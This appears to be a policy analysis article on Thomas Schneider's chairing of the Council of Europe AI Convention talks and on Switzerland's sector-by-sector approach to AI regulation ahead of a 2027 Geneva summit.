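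Individuals will not be able to sue under the Convention at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg either. Müller expects it to have some indirect effect there, because the court could consult it when someone complains that an AI tool violated their rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights. That would help people in Europe but not in the United States or Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

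### National security

The open letter also attacked the exemption for national security. Under Article 3(2), a state does not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. When ANSA asked about the exemption during the talks, Schneider said only that such exemptions are sensitive but "sometimes necessary - even in democratic societies".

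Müller objected that national security is a vague concept that states interpret very differently. They could invoke it for border control, predictions of terrorism or the surveillance of public spaces, where the people affected are often those whose rights are most at risk. The explanatory report narrows the exemption somewhat. The Convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when they are intended for other purposes.

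If the Convention creates no new rights, then exempting an activity takes none away, and a person under surveillance still has the right to private life. But the exemption frees the state from the treaty's duties to document the system, assess its risks and give her enough information to complain. Those duties are what the treaty adds, and people need them most when the state acts in secret. Some secrecy is unavoidable in this field, but a state could still assess the risks of a secret system and show the results to a judge or a parliamentary committee, which the Convention does not require.

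### The chair and the drafting room

Some critics blamed Schneider personally. Government delegates wrote the text in a drafting group that excluded civil society, academics and companies. Those groups could comment and propose amendments in plenary sessions, but some participants said that by then it was impossible to correct what governments had agreed. Rotenberg called the exclusion a "red flag". Swissinfo contrasted it with the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention, for which civil society had taken part in the talks alongside governments.

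Schneider replied that delegates can find a compromise and convince their governments that they gave everything only if they feel comfortable. Diplomats often say this, and it is probably true. This arrangement also meant that the people most likely to object to a weak clause about companies were outside the room when governments negotiated it.

The more serious charge was that Schneider had favoured the United States. He called this unfair and told Swissinfo that, when in doubt, he would include another proposed amendment in the document even if he was sure it could not win a majority. Euractiv had also suggested that Switzerland wanted a diplomatic success to help Alain Berset, a former Swiss minister, become the Council's secretary general. Schneider said he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years and that Berset "probably wouldn't even recognise me".

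The final text is modest evidence in Schneider's favour, because the United States did not get the pure opt-in it wanted. At EuroDIG, Hernández Ramos, whose country belongs to the EU camp, praised Schneider's work as chair, though he was sitting beside him.

Schneider has been open about wanting non-European states to join the convention. At EuroDIG he said that the media had criticised him for being too inviting to them, but that he was convinced a global treaty was worth attempting because companies outside Europe develop most AI systems. He told Swissinfo that other countries would not be inclined to sign a convention that considered only what was good for Europe, and that the global approach was part of his mandate. Swissinfo objected that his terms of reference required a global view of the subject, not as many signatures as possible. But Schneider did not invent the idea of including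 non-European states, since the Committee of Ministers had decided to let interested ones join the talks.

Schneider's supporters told Swissinfo that he had a tough job, that going global was the right approach, and that Council of Europe conventions are usually abstract. Several negotiators made a similar case in IGF's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024), a session he chaired. Fairchild said that most states had no AI legislation, so the negotiators had to set minimum standards where none existed. Mauricio Gibson of the British government warned that many countries would have found it hard to join an overly prescriptive treaty.

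Australia's ambassador, Brendan Dowling, praised the treaty at the same session for striking the right balance. He also said governments had been wrong to trust technology companies with safety and rights in the early days of software and social media. The open letter had made a similar argument, and his criticism is in tension with a clause that lets states rely on voluntary measures.

A speaker who had worked on Egypt's AI strategy had warned Schneider's panel at the IGF in 2022 that global negotiations tend to produce the "least common denominator", and she preferred regional treaties with bridges between them. Schneider hoped that weaker duties for companies would bring in the countries where the largest companies are. The United States signed the treaty but has not ratified it, and Swissinfo considered ratification almost impossible because it requires the support of two-thirds of the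 Senate. So far, Europe has accepted the weaker text without getting a binding American commitment in return.

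## Rules that can be revised, and how Switzerland applies the idea

In Delhi in February 2026, Schneider said that the Convention needs many more norms to complement it, some binding and some not, with more of them written for particular sectors. He hoped they would be "at least coherent in their logic and spirit". According to the transcript from Digital Watch, Switzerland will look for gaps in global and regional rules before it hosts an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Schneider expects states to keep adapting their rules for AI, as they still do with their rules for engines.

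### Nineteenth-century tools

He sees the way democracies make law as the obstacle. His interviewer at SATW quoted him as saying that we are "using 19th century tools to solve 21st century problems" and asked what should change. Schneider answered that industrialisation and the rise of nation states had sorted people into political camps such as entrepreneurs, employees, Christian conservatives and farmers. He said these camps fit people's lives less and less, and that legislative procedures have become too slow for the technology. He wants democracies to adapt their rules faster and to find new ways of representing a changing population, "possibly with the help of AI" and even across national borders.

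He did not explain how AI would help. One tool is Polis, which Taiwan used in 2015 to help decide how to regulate Uber. Participants voted on each other's short statements, and the software grouped participants by their votes and picked out statements that had support in every group. A ministry could use this to learn what people agree on, but it would not give people representatives they could vote out of office.

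Better representation is also hard to combine with faster lawmaking. Swiss lawmaking is slow partly because so many people have a say in it. The government normally gives the cantons, parties and associations at least three months to comment on a draft law. Both chambers of parliament then have to pass the same text, and opponents have 100 days to collect the 50,000 signatures needed to force a popular vote. Cutting any of these steps would save time but leave people less well represented.

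### Three meanings of "agile"

Rules can be agile in three ways: they can be so general that they rarely need changing, they can be voluntary and easy to change, or lawmakers can change them faster. Schneider supports all three but has said much less about how to speed up legislation than about the other two.

The Convention relies on general principles, and Schneider's office also sees a use for them in domestic law. In its report to the government, quoted in economiesuisse's *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, the office describes technology-neutral norms as a stable foundation while AI develops.

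Rules that aren't tied to a particular technology provide less legal certainty. Under Article 21 of the Swiss data protection act, a company must tell people when it has made an important decision about them solely by automated means, and they can ask for a human to review it. This rule applies to any software, so parliament does not have to amend it for each new model. But if a recruiter looks at a computer's ranking for ten seconds and then rejects everyone in the bottom half, it is unclear whether that decision was still made "solely" by automated means. The employer and the applicants may have to wait for a court to settle the question, which parliament left open.

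Voluntary codes can be much more precise. An industry association could specify how long the recruiter has to spend on each application, and change the figure at its next meeting. But companies can ignore the code, and a rejected applicant usually cannot sue over a breach. Parliament does not vote on it, and the companies it covers often help write it.

Faster legislation would keep the rules binding. Schneider calls for it in the SATW interview but does not propose a procedure. Switzerland already has a partial solution, in which parliament passes a short act and the government fills in the details by ordinance. The government can then change the ordinance without another vote in parliament or a referendum. This works well for technical details such as how long to keep a log, but poorly for deciding whether an office may use AI to withhold welfare payments, because voters should have a chance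 to reject that. Frequent changes also create uncertainty for companies, which may have to rebuild their software for each new version of the rules.

### The decision of February 2025

Switzerland has been trying to combine these methods since 12 February 2025, when the Federal Council, its government, decided to ratify the Convention and make the necessary changes to Swiss law. The Council wants to make those changes sector by sector where possible, and to limit general rules to areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. It based the decision on BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), a survey of the options by Schneider's office.

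The government rejected the option of ratifying the Convention and implementing it along the lines of the EU's AI Act. According to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, an article from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, this would have put Swiss companies under the same conditions as their EU competitors, which could have made it easier to sell in the EU, but it would also have brought dense regulation to Switzerland. The government's choice spares companies that sell only in Switzerland from that regulation. Those that sell AI systems in the EU have to comply with the AI Act anyway, and may now have two sets of rules to follow.

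Schneider calls the result a "middle way". He told SATW that a draft law dealing mainly with the public sector would go out for consultation by the end of 2026. Private companies would face specific binding duties, for example on transparency, where fundamental rights require them. The Federal Office of Justice was working out the details, while OFCOM coordinated work with the private sector on industry solutions and codes of conduct.

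The draft has not appeared. On 28 October 2026 the government took note of the progress so far, and Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) gives spring 2027 as the new date for the consultation. That day OFCOM published a report on measures in the various sectors and a guide to writing a voluntary AI code, which it describes as a toolbox for associations and companies. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes a plan with two levels, one of binding measures and one of guidelines and voluntary commitments; so far, only the voluntary level has produced anything a company can use.

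This supports Schneider's complaint about speed. More than two years will have passed between the decision and the consultation, and a law is unlikely to take effect before 2029. Switzerland will therefore probably not provide one of the four ratifications the Convention still needs soon. But nineteenth-century procedures in parliament cannot have caused the delay so far, because parliament has not received a bill. According to the Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence*, the justice department is drafting it with other federal offices, including the departments responsible for communications and foreign affairs. A sectoral approach requires a lot of this coordination, which takes time.

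### Whether sectoral law is easier to revise

For its report on the sectors, OFCOM sent a questionnaire to federal offices. It found that the problems are similar everywhere, with transparency, data protection and discrimination recurring, but that their importance differs by sector. The finding fits the government's plan fairly well, because it supports having general rules and adjusting them by sector. It fits less well with the wish to legislate by sector wherever possible, because ten separate amendments would be a slow way to solve a transparency problem if ten sectors shared it.

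A bill on journalism shows how quickly a narrow law can become outdated. In June 2025 the government proposed that large technology companies should pay media organisations for using their content. According to Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025), both chambers of parliament sent the bill back because they wanted it to take account of AI. The government now has to examine how AI affects search engines, platforms and payment for journalism. A broader wording, covering anyone who makes commercial use of journalists' work, might not have become outdated when chatbots arrived.

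The government has chosen a different structure for cybersecurity. In September 2026 it ordered a draft, due by June 2027, of a single cybersecurity act that would combine three projects parliament had asked for. It argues that it will then have to amend one act instead of several when technology or European law changes (Conseil fédéral, 2026). The act would impose binding requirements on makers, importers and sellers of hardware and software, and would ban the sale of insecure products.

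The act would add common rules while keeping existing sectoral rules, such as those for telecoms and electricity, in force. Schneider's "middle way" also allows common rules. But the government's reasoning about cybersecurity applies equally to AI. When many sectors need the same duty, one general rule is easier to revise than many sectoral ones. Sectoral law is easier to revise only when the problem is specific to one sector, because a change to the rules for medical AI, for example, then doesn't have to wait for agreement on rules for banks.

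### Why Schneider wants regulation

Schneider still sees a need for rules on AI. When SATW's interviewer pointed out that many Swiss companies feel that regulation holds them back, he replied that markets need certain rules to function. Companies and investors need stable conditions, and they also need consumers and society to trust that someone will limit the damage. He said the art is to create the right incentives with the simplest and least bureaucratic means.

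Schneider wrote in *Die Volkswirtschaft*, a Swiss magazine on economic policy, that the global debate had shifted from avoiding risks to a race for investment since President Trump took office. When the interviewer raised the article, he added that the geopolitical situation had already been changing before then. He concluded that supporters of international rules must find new, convincing arguments for why everyone is better off following them.

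Trust is a sensible argument to make to businesses, though Schneider offered no evidence for it in the interview. A hospital may well hesitate to buy a diagnostic tool if it cannot tell good tools from bad ones, so a rule that keeps bad tools off the market would help honest sellers. But the same argument counts against relying on voluntary codes. A hospital gains little from a seller's promise that nobody checks, so a code would need audits or penalties to create much trust. Schneider's call for stability also limits how agile the rules can be, because investors who want reliable conditions do not want the rules to change every year.

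### Pressure before the Geneva summit

Business groups want the government to do less. The country's main business federation, economiesuisse, warns in *KI in der Schweiz* (March 2026) that hasty action could stifle AI's development. It accepts that the public has to be able to trust AI, but it wants any regulation to be based on principles, technology-neutral and fitted to existing law, which leaves little room for a special AI statute. Schneider agrees about principles and existing law, but the draft he described to SATW includes binding duties for companies that use AI.

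Albert Rösti, the minister whose department includes OFCOM, signed the Convention for Switzerland in March 2025. In Geneva in July 2026, he supported international regulation of AI but wanted to keep it as limited as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026). Schneider's emphasis was different in Delhi five months earlier, when he spoke of "many more binding and non-binding norms". The two positions are compatible if most of the new norms are national or voluntary. Still, Rösti's preference for a minimum does not establish Schneider's own view, nor does Schneider's speech commit the government to more norms.

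Many members of parliament want the summit to focus on global AI risks, a demand that Schurter says has support in every parliamentary group. About 30 members of the two chambers also formed a parliamentary group on AI in October. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) links the group's formation to the coming consultation and the summit. The group has milder aims, which ICTjournal's *Un nouveau groupe parlementaire veut renforcer la place suisse de l’IA* (2026) lists as good conditions for innovation and responsible use of AI, and Schneider could support both.

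The most specific demand came from Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat from Schaffhausen. In the autumn session, she and 14 co-signatories submitted a motion that would instruct the government to use the summit to start an international process. The process would aim for an ambitious, legally binding agreement to control severe risks from especially powerful AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government rejected the motion in November, though it partly shared the concern. The rejection is only a recommendation, because a motion binds the government if both chambers adopt it.

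Schneider told SATW that he wants the summit to contribute to international governance, strengthen Geneva as a centre for cooperation and present Switzerland as a place for AI research and business. He also hopes that AI will improve people's lives around the world and that the environment will be protected. He did not mention severe risks when describing these goals. He said Switzerland will concentrate on topics that could attract the broadest possible consensus, because a small country cannot impose its ideas on others.

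This is a fair reason to doubt that Geneva could produce a treaty on powerful AI. A treaty without the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models, would achieve little. But de Ventura's motion asks only for negotiations to begin, which requires less agreement than finishing them.

Schneider's complaint about slow lawmaking is, if anything, a reason to start negotiating soon. Agile governance depends on being able to correct mistakes. If a welfare office wrongly withholds payments, the government can pay the families and change the rule, but it could not undo an epidemic that someone started by using a general-purpose model to make a pathogen. Work on the Convention began in 2019 and the treaty is still not in force, so states that wait for clear evidence of such a danger before negotiating are likely to finish too late.
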